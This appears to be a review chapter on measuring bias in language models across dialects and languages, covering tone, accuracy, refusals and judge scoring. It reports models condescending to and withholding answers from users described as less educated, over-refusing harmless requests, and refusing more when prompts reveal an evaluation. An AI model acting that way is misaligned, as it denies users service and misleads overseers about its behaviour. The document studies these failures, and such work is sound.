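Tone has no answer key, so a tester has to ask people to judge it. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, though both models are now mainly of historical interest. They collected about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English: Standard American, Standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. Native speakers of each variety rated the models' replies from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including stereotyping, condescension and comprehension of the message.

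The table compares GPT-3.5's average ratings for the eight other varieties with those for the two standard ones.

| Quality | Difference from the standard varieties |
|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher |
| Comprehension | 9% lower |
| Naturalness | 8% lower |
| Respect | 10% higher |

The figures for stereotyping and demeaning content are those Ugwuanyi quotes; the review by Smith and colleagues gives lower ones. AAE was an exception on stereotyping, since its speakers did not rate the replies as more stereotyping than speakers of the standard varieties did. Fleisig and colleagues wonder whether the developers had worked on AAE in particular, but have no evidence of it.

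The percentages may make the differences sound larger than they are, since a rise from 1.6 to 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 is an increase of 25 per cent. The messages also came from different kinds of text. The American and British ones were Reddit posts about cities, the Indian and Kenyan ones were personal letters, and the Singaporean ones were text messages. Each group of speakers rated only the replies to its own variety, so some of the difference could come from stricter raters or different subject matter. A better test would use messages with the same content in each variety and have the same people rate all the replies without seeing which version the user had sent.

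Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with an instruction to match the style of the message, so their results don't show how it replied by default. Its imitations were 10 per cent better on comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but 18 per cent worse on stereotyping. One Singaporean rater called the exaggerated Singlish in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". Stereotyping ratings worsened more for the standard varieties (39 per cent) than for the others (14 per cent), which narrowed the gap between them.

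Kou and colleagues provide newer evidence about formality, one of the nine qualities. They compared open models' replies to dialect users with their replies to equally informal SAE users. After preference tuning, the replies to dialect users were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons and more formal in none. A less formal reply is not necessarily friendlier, so a tester would still need to collect ratings from dialect speakers to find out whether current chatbots condescend to them.

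### Users described as less educated

A model may also give a worse answer because of what it has been told about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short user biography before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions and on 1,000 science exam questions.

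All three models were significantly less accurate on the misconception questions when a biography described the user as less educated or as a non-native speaker than when there was no biography. The results were weaker on the science questions, where Claude 3 Opus did significantly worse for less educated users but GPT-4's drop was not significant. Accuracy dropped most for users described as both less educated and non-native speakers.

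The questions were the same for every user, so misunderstanding a dialect can't explain these drops. A lack of knowledge can't explain them either when the model answered the same question correctly for someone else. The models must have been using the biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two possible causes, neither of which the experiment tests: stereotypes in the training text, and raters who knew little about a topic and rewarded answers that matched what they already believed.

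Claude 3 Opus also failed to choose an answer for almost 11 per cent of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. Condescending or mocking language appeared in 44 per cent of its refusals to less educated users. In one refusal, it described the terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

Language models wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, but chatbots with a memory feature can store similar details from earlier conversations, so the problem could still arise in practice.

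The results also don't apply directly to people who write in a dialect without describing themselves, because dialect and stated identity can have opposite effects, as Haq and Saldías found for refusals. For accuracy, Elle found that GPT-5.5 does worse on AAE problems even without a description of the user. A test of a current chatbot should therefore include matched texts with and without a biography, and score both sets of answers the same way.

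### Counting features in the reply

A tester could find out which variety a model replies in by counting the features of the user's variety in the reply. Fleisig and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5, using ten distinctive features per variety. Its replies contained 78 per cent as many Standard American English features as the messages did, and 72 per cent as many British ones. The figure was 16 per cent for Indian English, 13 per cent for Nigerian, 10 per cent for Kenyan, and between 2 and 4 per cent for the other five varieties.

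Among the eight varieties outside the two standards, replies kept more features when the variety had more potential speakers. This fits the exposure explanation, since a variety with more speakers probably has more text. But the researchers estimated speakers of most varieties from whole national populations, and some of the feature counts are very small. The Jamaican figure, for example, comes from 51 features in the messages and one in the replies.

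Simple counts have two other problems. Many SAE features, such as the *-s* in *that helps*, appear in any standard reply, whoever sent the message. And some of the features GPT-3.5 kept were just words repeated from the message, such as the name of the Kenyan dish *nyama choma*. Kou and colleagues designed their convergence ratio to deal with both.

They start with density, the number of times a writer uses a variety's features divided by the number of places where the writer could have used them. Someone who writes *y'all* three times and *you* once to address a group has a density of 0.75 for that feature. They then compare the model's replies to dialect requests with its replies to the same requests in SAE:

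convergence ratio = (density in replies to dialect − density in replies to SAE) / (density in dialect requests − density in SAE requests)

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Text | Features used | Possible places | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in AAE | 60 | 100 | 0.600 |
| The same requests in SAE | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Replies to the AAE requests | 4 | 200 | 0.020 |
| Replies to the SAE requests | 1 | 200 | 0.005 |

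The ratio is (0.020 − 0.005)/(0.600 − 0) = 0.025, so the difference between the replies is 2.5 per cent of the difference between the requests. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two differences are equal, and a ratio of 0 would mean that the replies don't differ. A negative ratio would mean that the model uses the features less often when the user writes in dialect than when the user writes in SAE. Subtracting the density in replies to SAE removes features that the model uses with everyone. It also cancels many of the detector's mistakes, because they tend to occur about as often in both sets of replies.

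Kou and colleagues ignore quotations and any run of four or more words that also appears in the request, because a model that writes only SAE could produce AAE features by repeating the user's words. For example, a user might write "My boss says the budget been canceled this month", and the reply might begin "If your boss says the budget been canceled", which copies the missing *has*. If the replies to AAE requests in the earlier example contained ten more features in copied phrases, counting them would raise the density to 14/210, or 0.067, and the ratio to 0.10. The model would seem to converge four times as much, even though it had written no more AAE of its own.

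The filter doesn't catch single words, so a reply that reuses *colour* from the request in a new sentence still counts. This is weaker evidence of convergence than a British spelling the user never wrote. The filter makes little difference. Without it, the ratio for OLMo-2-7B after preference tuning rises only from 0.058 to 0.066 for British spelling and stays at 0.001 for AAE.

### Results for five chatbots

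In October 2026, Kou and colleagues sent five commercial chatbots the same 100 requests, each written in every variety and in SAE, and collected one reply to each version from each chatbot. These are the convergence ratios.

| Chatbot | British English | Informal SAE | AAE | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.187 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 | 0.022 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
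| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.089 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.190 | 0.037 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.191 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

Spelling, Singlish and Pidgin features have too few clear places where they could occur, so for those columns the researchers used features per 100 words instead of density. This makes small differences between columns hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to explain the large ones.

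The chatbots adopted some British spelling, with ratios from 0.089 to 0.207, and almost no AAE, with a ratio of at most 0.009. They hardly matched informal SAE either, so the low AAE ratios may partly reflect a general tendency to answer casual messages in tidy prose. British spelling is also easier to add to a standard reply than AAE grammar. So although the gap looks like a preference for the prestigious variety, it may partly have other causes.

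Nigerian Pidgin is the clearest exception to a prestige order. It shares the bottom prestige tier with AAE, but all five chatbots matched Pidgin much more than they matched AAE. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi also matched it more than they matched British English. Kimi's replies to Pidgin differed from its replies to SAE half as much as the requests differed. If the chatbots were only avoiding varieties with low standing, they would have answered Pidgin in standard English too.

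One possible reason is that Pidgin differs so much from SAE that chatbots treat it as a separate language, as they do when they answer a French question in French, whereas they may treat AAE as informal English, which they usually answer in standard English. Another possible reason is that developers have discouraged chatbots from imitating AAE because an imitation could seem mocking. The chatbots may also have been trained on more conversations in Pidgin than in AAE.

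A tester could check these explanations by gradually increasing the amount of Pidgin in a request. If the replies change suddenly from standard English to Pidgin, the chatbot is probably switching languages, while a gradual change would look more like convergence. Testing another stigmatised variety that is far from SAE, such as Jamaican Creole, would show whether Pidgin is a special case.

Open models matched Pidgin much less. Kou and colleagues write that the maximum for open models after tuning was 0.046, but their results include 0.061 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both figures are well below the lowest chatbot figure, 0.116. A high ratio doesn't mean the Pidgin was good, because the ratio counts features and doesn't measure whether a Nigerian reader would find the reply natural.

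As a partial check on the rule-converted requests, the researchers gave five families of open models real AAE tweets and SAE versions written by people. Convergence after tuning was again close to zero (at most 0.017). They did not repeat this check with the commercial chatbots.

### Writing AAE on request

A model that never replies in AAE may still be able to write it. Kou and colleagues told three open models that the user wrote in AAE and instructed them to reply in the same variety. They then compared how often AAE features appeared in the replies and in real AAE tweets. A score of 1 means that the model used the features at least as often as the people who wrote the tweets.

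| Model after preference tuning | Default reply | Reply in AAE on request |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.009 | 0.567 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.009 | 0.588 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.015 | 0.411 |

Standard English replies therefore don't show that these models can't produce AAE. The researchers did not publish the same comparison for the five commercial chatbots, but larger models would probably do at least as well. The instruction had to name the variety to work. When the researchers told OLMo-2-7B just to match the user's style, its convergence ratio for AAE rose only from 0.001 to 0.003.

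The scores measure how often features appear, not whether the model uses them correctly. A model could score well by adding *ain't* and *y'all* to otherwise standard sentences, or by writing *he be runnin* about a man on his first run. Speakers would have to judge the replies for naturalness and stereotyping, as they did for ChatGPT's imitations. Some speakers may not want a chatbot to write in their variety, so low convergence is not necessarily a fault.

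### Adapting to social class

Speech varies with social class as well as with region and ethnicity. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from lower-class communities, identified by topics such as poverty and frugality, and upper-class ones, identified by hobbies such as golf and sailing. They gave GPT-5, Gemma 3, Mistral Small and Qwen3 the first 25 words of each text, asked for the rest, and compared the result with the original text on 94 measures of style, such as word length and the share of pronouns.

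The models adapted only slightly. Their texts followed some of the differences between the groups, such as the more frequent pronouns and adverbs in lower-class posts. Telling the models to use the same style, tone and diction made little difference. When the prompt also named the writer's class, the models often exaggerated the differences. For lower-class writers, all four then used shorter words than the writers themselves did, and for upper-class writers they used longer ones. The models sometimes got the direction of a difference wrong. For example, upper-class people wrote shorter posts, but Mistral and Qwen wrote longer ones for them. As in the German and Dutch experiments, naming the group had a stronger effect than showing its language.

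Bassignana and colleagues also report that models tend to imitate upper-class style better, which would fit a prestige order. The evidence is thin. It comes from an additional test with Gemma alone, in which they gave the model 20 to 80 words of each Reddit post. Gemma's style was closer to the upper-class writers' when it had 80 words, but the amount of text made little difference overall.

The human groups differed very little on some measures. By one standard readability formula, the upper-class Reddit posts were about a seventh of a US school grade harder to read. A model would have to detect such small differences from 25 words, so weak adaptation is not surprising. The groups also wrote about different things, and someone describing a debt may use more pronouns than someone comparing golf clubs, whatever their class. The researchers argue that their measures capture structure and not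 topic, but this is doubtful for two of them, pronoun use and word concreteness.

Continuing someone's post also differs from answering a user, because the model has to write as that person. A model could do this well and still answer everyone in SAE. A more direct test for class differences would compare the accuracy and style of a model's replies to questions on the same topic from people who have reported their income and education.

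## Testing refusals across languages and dialects

When a model refuses a request, there is no answer to grade, so refusals need a separate test. The results are harder to interpret than accuracy scores because a refusal is sometimes the right response. If a model refuses fewer requests in Swahili than in English, Swahili speakers may be getting fewer pointless refusals or more harmful answers, and the size of the gap doesn't show which.

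### Two rates for each language

The tester needs harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. For example, a tester might send 200 requests of each kind in two languages. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 180 (90%) | 120 (60%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
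| All requests refused | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| Harmful rate minus harmless rate | 80 points | 20 points |

Speakers of B get more harmful answers and four times as many pointless refusals, but a tester who looked only at the total would find no gap. The last row measures how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. It is 100 for a perfect model and 0 for one that refuses at random. Testers should still report both rates, because a model that refused 80 per cent of harmful requests and no harmless ones would also get 80 points.

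To compare languages, a tester also needs harmless requests that models refuse often enough. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models consistently refuse at most 2.8 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest, an older test set, but 15 to 45 per cent of those in FalseReject, a newer one. XSTest would therefore produce too few refusals for the comparison.

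A refusal may also come from a filter rather than the model. Some companies run a filter that blocks requests before the model finishes answering, and some run another that checks the answer. On one hard set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4 per cent of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2 per cent, so the filter caused about three quarters of the refusals. Filters and models may react differently to a language, so testers should record their refusals separately where they can.

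Some replies to harmful requests neither refuse nor answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined how models replied to harmful requests when they had not called a tool. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 65.5 per cent of replies in Lao and 54.1 per cent in Haitian Creole were refusals. Some of the others were harmless only because the model couldn't understand the request or answer in the language. A tester who counts only harmful answers would mistake this inability for safe behaviour.

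### Refusals in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ran a two-sided test on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl. High-resource languages make up more than 1 per cent of it and low-resource languages less than 0.1 per cent. These are the averages for the three models.

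| Resource level | Examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (10 languages) | English, Polish, Japanese | 87.9% | 1.1% | 86.8 |
| Medium (7) | Arabic, Greek, Hindi | 78.9% | 1.7% | 77.2 |
| Low (6) | Swahili, Khmer, Yoruba | 43.9% | 9.8% | 34.1 |

Models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little text, so more of these requests succeed. The size of the drop depends on the model. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 94.5 per cent in high-resource languages to 70.3 per cent in low-resource ones, while Qwen's fell from 85.6 to 28.8 per cent.

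Aziz and colleagues describe refusals of harmless requests as low throughout, but these refusals were about nine times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Yoruba accounts for part of the gap, and without it the low-resource average is 6.5 per cent. Qwen hardly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba, refusing 43.5 per cent of the harmful ones and 39.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Taken alone, the rate for harmful requests would suggest relatively good protection, since it was Qwen's highest for any low-resource language.

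The refusal rates are uncertain. Google Translate produced the non-English requests, and a badly translated request may no longer be clearly harmful. GPT-4o mini classified each reply as a refusal or not. When people checked 600 of these classifications, all in low-resource languages, they counted 127 refusals, compared with GPT-4o mini's 146. The true rates in these languages may be lower than the table shows. The study didn't measure how many of the unrefused harmful requests got a usable answer. The three models are small and date from 2024, so the figures don't describe current commercial chatbots.

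### Whether the models fail to understand

A common explanation for the drop is that models understand low-resource languages too poorly to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues tested this by examining the models' internal states. Each layer of a model represents a request as a long list of numbers. At one middle layer, the researchers averaged the lists for harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction *v* that points from harmless to harmful:

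*v* = (μ<sub>harmful</sub> − μ<sub>harmless</sub>) / ‖μ<sub>harmful</sub> − μ<sub>harmless</sub>‖

A request with the list *h* then gets the harmfulness score *h*·*v*.

The researchers used this direction to score requests in all 23 languages. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests using AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. The models' internal states therefore contained information about harm in many cases where the models didn't refuse.

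Harmful requests had lower scores in low-resource languages. Suppose a model tends to refuse anything that scores above 6. In English, harmful requests score about 9 and harmless ones about 2, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. In a low-resource language, they score about 5 and 1. Harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, but both fall below 6, so the model answers both.

Strengthening the direction inside the models restored many of the missing refusals. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the internal states and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They strengthened the direction when the classifier marked a request as harmful and removed it otherwise. In low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8 to 12.7 per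 cent.

This is good evidence that the models have some information about harm in these languages. It suggests a narrower version of the exposure explanation, in which safety training covered too few languages to link that information reliably to a refusal. The experiment doesn't test this cause directly, and a shortage of ordinary text could also lower the scores.

It is also unclear how much understanding a high score requires. The harmless requests were everyday instructions and the harmful ones were openly dangerous, so a direction could separate them mostly by subject rather than by what the user wants to do. A harder test would include harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as how to store a poison safely. Low scores also don't explain every failure. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly marked as harmful about two thirds of the harmful requests that still got through.

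### Gaps in the opposite direction

Some larger models refuse more often in languages with less text. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gave models harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. When the prompts suggested ordinary use, Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9 per cent of them in English, 91.5 per cent in Telugu and 93.0 per cent in Kannada. Qwen3-32B refused less often in the Indian languages (63.8 to 76.4 per cent) than in English (80.9 per cent). Gemma's high rates could mean better protection or more caution about everything in those languages, and it's impossible to tell which from harmful prompts alone.

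In the same experiment, all the models refused more in every language when the prompt stated that it was part of an evaluation. That statement can also hide differences between languages. The gap between Qwen3-32B's refusal rates in English and in the Indian language where it refused least shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Testers should therefore make their prompts look like ordinary requests.

Refusals of harmless requests show no consistent pattern across languages. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. Most of GPT-5.2's refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8 per cent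 for "Black person", but this is probably the group's share of all refusals, because 30 of 169 is 17.8 per cent. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 sentences about that group, or 60 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that English wording triggers the refusals, which fits safety training done mainly in English. They consider the sentences neutral and so call the refusals false, but this is debatable because a sentence such as "A Black person tends to..." invites a stereotype. Stereotypes appeared in 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.2's English completions about race and 51.2 per cent of its Swahili ones. The refusals may explain some of that difference, because the researchers counted them as completions.

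Medical questions are a clearer case, since people need the answers. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 medical questions to four commercial models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused about 16 of the 3,600 (0.44 per cent), 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused about 2, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. So GPT-4o refused Swahili speakers slightly more often than others, but on a different task GPT-5.2 refused them less often than English speakers.

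### Government and developer tests

In 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without identifying which model produced which. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the models' instructions. Human annotators decided whether each reply was acceptable.

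On average, annotators accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's replies and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 per cent below the best other language for one model and 14 per cent below for the other. In Cantonese, which has no standard written form, the models did about as well as in English, though on a smaller set of prompts. The main score combines safety with relevance, so it doesn't show over-refusal separately.

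The institutes also had a language model grade the replies, and its grades differed from the human annotators' on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese replies and 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones. Errors of that size could create or hide a gap of 10 per cent between languages. The most common problem was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway, which the grading model often accepted. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" would also be unreliable, because refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a direct no.

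Whether a request is harmful can also depend on the country. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and Canadian annotators pointed out that the poem's copyright has expired in Canada. Refusing such a request would be over-refusal there, but right in a country where the poem is still under copyright.

Developers publish some multilingual results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67 per cent of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On the company's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it gave a harmless response to 99.53 per cent of the harmful requests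 and refused 0.34 per cent of the harmless ones.

These figures pool all seven languages, so a weakness in one could disappear in the average. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions minimal differences between the same seven languages on harmful requests. But all seven are high- or medium-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds above, so the tests leave out low-resource languages, where smaller models did worst. The September tests of harmful and harmless requests have no separate results for dialects. Anthropic also ran them without some of the safeguards used in its products, so users may see more refusals than these tests found.

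### Stated identity and dialect

Haq and Saldías compared the effects of dialect and stated identity, using only harmless prompts. They took 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to respond to each in one sentence. They used six versions of the instruction, which produced about 26,600 responses. In three versions, the user stated a race or nationality in SAE. In the other three, the user stated no identity and wrote in AAE, Singlish or SAE. Qwen never refused. The table shows Gemma's refusals.

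| Instruction | Refused |
|---|---|
| SAE, user says he is Black | 28.9% |
| SAE, user says he is white | 20.7% |
| SAE, user says he is Singaporean | 18.8% |
| AAE, no stated identity | 5.4% |
| SAE, no stated identity | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 0.8% |

The evidence that naming a race has an effect is convincing, because the prompts for Black and white users differ by only one word and the gap is 8.2 points. Poole-Dayan and colleagues likewise found that stating a user's background can make a model withhold answers.

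The researchers also conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training. The table doesn't support this for AAE, because Gemma refused AAE prompts slightly more often than SAE prompts that stated no identity. The AAE rate is low only compared with prompts that state an identity. The paper's estimate that implicit prompts cut the odds of refusal by 99.88 per cent has the same problem, because the implicit group includes the plain SAE prompt. Only Singlish had a clearly lower refusal rate than plain SAE. Since none of the requests were harmful, the experiment can't show whether dialect weakens protection against harmful ones.

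Of the 1,743 replies that the researchers counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals. The other 1,705 were replies such as a request for the full prompt. Asking for more is reasonable when the prompt is a fragment such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". Gemma did this more often for Black users, who had to write a second message to get an answer. This difference in service matters, but a safety mechanism may not be the cause.

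The low rate for Singlish could also come from the wording. Each dialect had only one instruction, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model and checked against linguistic guidelines, without native speakers. The AAE version, as printed, contains "hit with a me", which looks more like a typing error than AAE. The instruction was in dialect, but the sentence opening stayed in SAE. A better test would have several speakers of each dialect write the whole request, and include an equally informal SAE version.

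Haq and Saldías also report that dialect users got less sanitised answers. A classifier estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that each reply portrayed its subject negatively, and the researchers subtracted its estimate for the original Wikipedia text. The result was 0.006 higher for AAE and 0.016 higher for Singlish than for the SAE baseline, differences that users would be unlikely to notice. As an example, the paper quotes a blunt reply about a politician's corruption conviction, but its appendix lists that reply under the SAE prompt.

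### Prestige, resource level or neither

On present evidence, which is thin for dialects, refusals don't follow prestige. AAE and Singlish are both stigmatised, but Gemma refused prompts in AAE about as often as those in plain SAE, and prompts in Singlish less often. Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala are low-resource languages in the study by Aziz and colleagues, yet governments and schools use them and they have high standing at home. They have less prestige worldwide than English or French, which may be one reason developers give them less attention. If so, the companies rank these languages lower in their priorities, but the model hasn't necessarily learned contempt for the speakers.

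Resource level explains more of the variation in refusal rates, at least for harmful requests to small open models, but it still leaves large differences unexplained. In one low-resource language, Gemma refused 86.2 per cent of the harmful requests and Qwen refused 22.9 per cent of the same ones. Llama's rate ranged from 57.0 to 92.7 per cent among the ten high-resource languages. In an experiment described in *PowerBench* (2026), five models were asked to translate criminal-law rulings into English, French, German and Italian. Two models refused often, and their rates varied between the four languages, although all four have plenty of text and high prestige.

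How each developer trained its model therefore probably matters at least as much as the language. For harmless requests, neither a language's prestige nor its resource level predicts even the direction of the gap, so results for one company's model are little help in predicting another's.

A stronger test of prestige would compare two varieties of one language, with harmful and harmless requests in both. IndoSafety, a dataset that Aziz and colleagues also used, already has harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian that native speakers have checked. A tester could add harmless requests in the same two styles and report all four refusal rates. If a model refused more harmless requests in colloquial Indonesian but no more harmful ones, the extra refusals would make it less useful to those users without protecting anyone. Even then, the tester would need to check how much colloquial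 text the model was trained on before attributing the difference to prestige.

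## Testing how judges and reward models score text

Models also score text, often without a person checking the result. Companies use the scores to block harmful replies and to decide which model did best on a benchmark. Developers also use the scores to train chatbots, which can pick up the scorer's biases.

Some scorers are the reward models used in preference tuning. Others are automatic judges, which are general language models prompted to grade an answer, usually from 1 to 5, or to pick the better of two.

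### Three kinds of test

A tester can have the model score one answer alone, compare two answers in the same language, or compare answers in different languages. The three tests can give different results for the same scorer. For example, a hypothetical scorer that adds one point to every Hindi answer would give a Hindi answer a higher score when judging it alone and favor it over an equally good answer in another language, but the extra point would not affect a comparison between two Hindi answers.

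| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4 | 5 |
| Bad answer | 2 | 3 |

When this scorer compares two Hindi answers, it always picks the good one, because both get the extra point. When it scores answers one at a time, a filter that accepts scores of 3 or higher blocks the bad English answer but lets the bad Hindi one through. When it compares a good English answer with an equally good Hindi one, it picks the Hindi one.

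Developers usually validate scorers on pairs of answers in the same language. They report pairwise accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. The invented scorer would get 100 per cent in both languages, so pairwise accuracy can't detect this kind of bias.

Single scores also tend to agree less with people's judgements than comparisons do. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used automatic judges. One measured agreement between judges and people in Indian languages using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.49 for comparisons and 0.31 for single scores, and agreement in Bengali was especially low on both.

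### Higher scores for languages with less text

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four reward models and four automatic judges score the same answers in 23 languages. The answers came from RewardBench and its translations. Each request in RewardBench has a better and a worse answer, and the researchers scored only the worse ones because the better ones get scores too close together to show much difference between languages.

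These are some of the average scores. The researchers rescaled the reward models' scores to average them, so the order of the languages is more informative than the numbers.

| Language | Judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
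| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Languages with less text generally got higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81. The judges showed a similar but weaker pattern. Indonesian was an exception. The reward models scored it almost as low as English, although it has far less text.

Prestige is unlikely to explain these scores, because English and French have high standing in much of the world yet are near the bottom of both lists. The results also provide little evidence about languages with very little text, such as Swahili and Yoruba, because none of these are among the 23 languages.

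Two later judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on the safety requests and the harder chat requests, with rank correlations between −0.58 and −0.73. Their highest and lowest language averages differed by 0.55 to 1.28 points on the five-point scale. Zhou, Resck and colleagues call these "frontier" judges, but both models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since.

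The judges' scores may partly reflect the language of their instructions, which the researchers translated to match each answer. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found that translating instructions this way raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. However, the reward models showed the stronger pattern even though they received no grading instructions.

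### One threshold for every language

These differences matter most when a company uses one cut-off score for every language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues set the cut-off at the median, so about half of all answers passed. These are the results for one reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, on the safety requests.

| | English | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 93% | 87% |
| Answers accepted | 23% | 67% |

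A filter based on the model's scores accepts almost three times as many answers in Ukrainian as in English. The researchers scored the worse answer from each pair, so a good filter would block most of these answers. A developer who looked only at pairwise accuracy would miss this problem, because the model does well on that measure in both languages.

One of the requests asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the assumption that it does, and the worse one accepts it. The reward model ranks the two correctly in both languages, but it scores the worse answer −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. The filter's cut-off lies between these scores, so it blocks the worse answer in English but accepts it in Ukrainian.

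Across the four reward models and four types of request, the acceptance rates of the most and least accepted languages differed by 33.4 percentage points on average. The experiment doesn't show how the models score good answers. If they also give good English answers low scores, English speakers may lose some of those answers while Ukrainian speakers get more bad ones.

The researchers then tried a simple correction. They calculated how far each language's average was from the overall average and subtracted that amount from all its scores, which reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points. They also report that the correction removed all the variation between the language averages, which it does by definition. They estimated and tested the correction on the same answers, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

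Some of the remaining gap arises because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, so two languages with the same average can have different percentages of answers above the cut-off. English scores had the largest spread, and Persian, Turkish and Hindi scores had the smallest.

### English answers against other languages

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges, including GPT-5.1, to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions. They used 11,478 questions, each in English and 14 other languages, and told the judges to ignore the language of the answers.

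When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than guessing. The judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which have more text online, so the amount of text doesn't fully explain this order. The gap between English and the other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering. *MM-Eval* (2024) had similarly found that scorers were less accurate in low-resource languages on most tasks but not on reasoning.

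The researchers then put an English answer against one in another language. They measured the preference for English as

English preference = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

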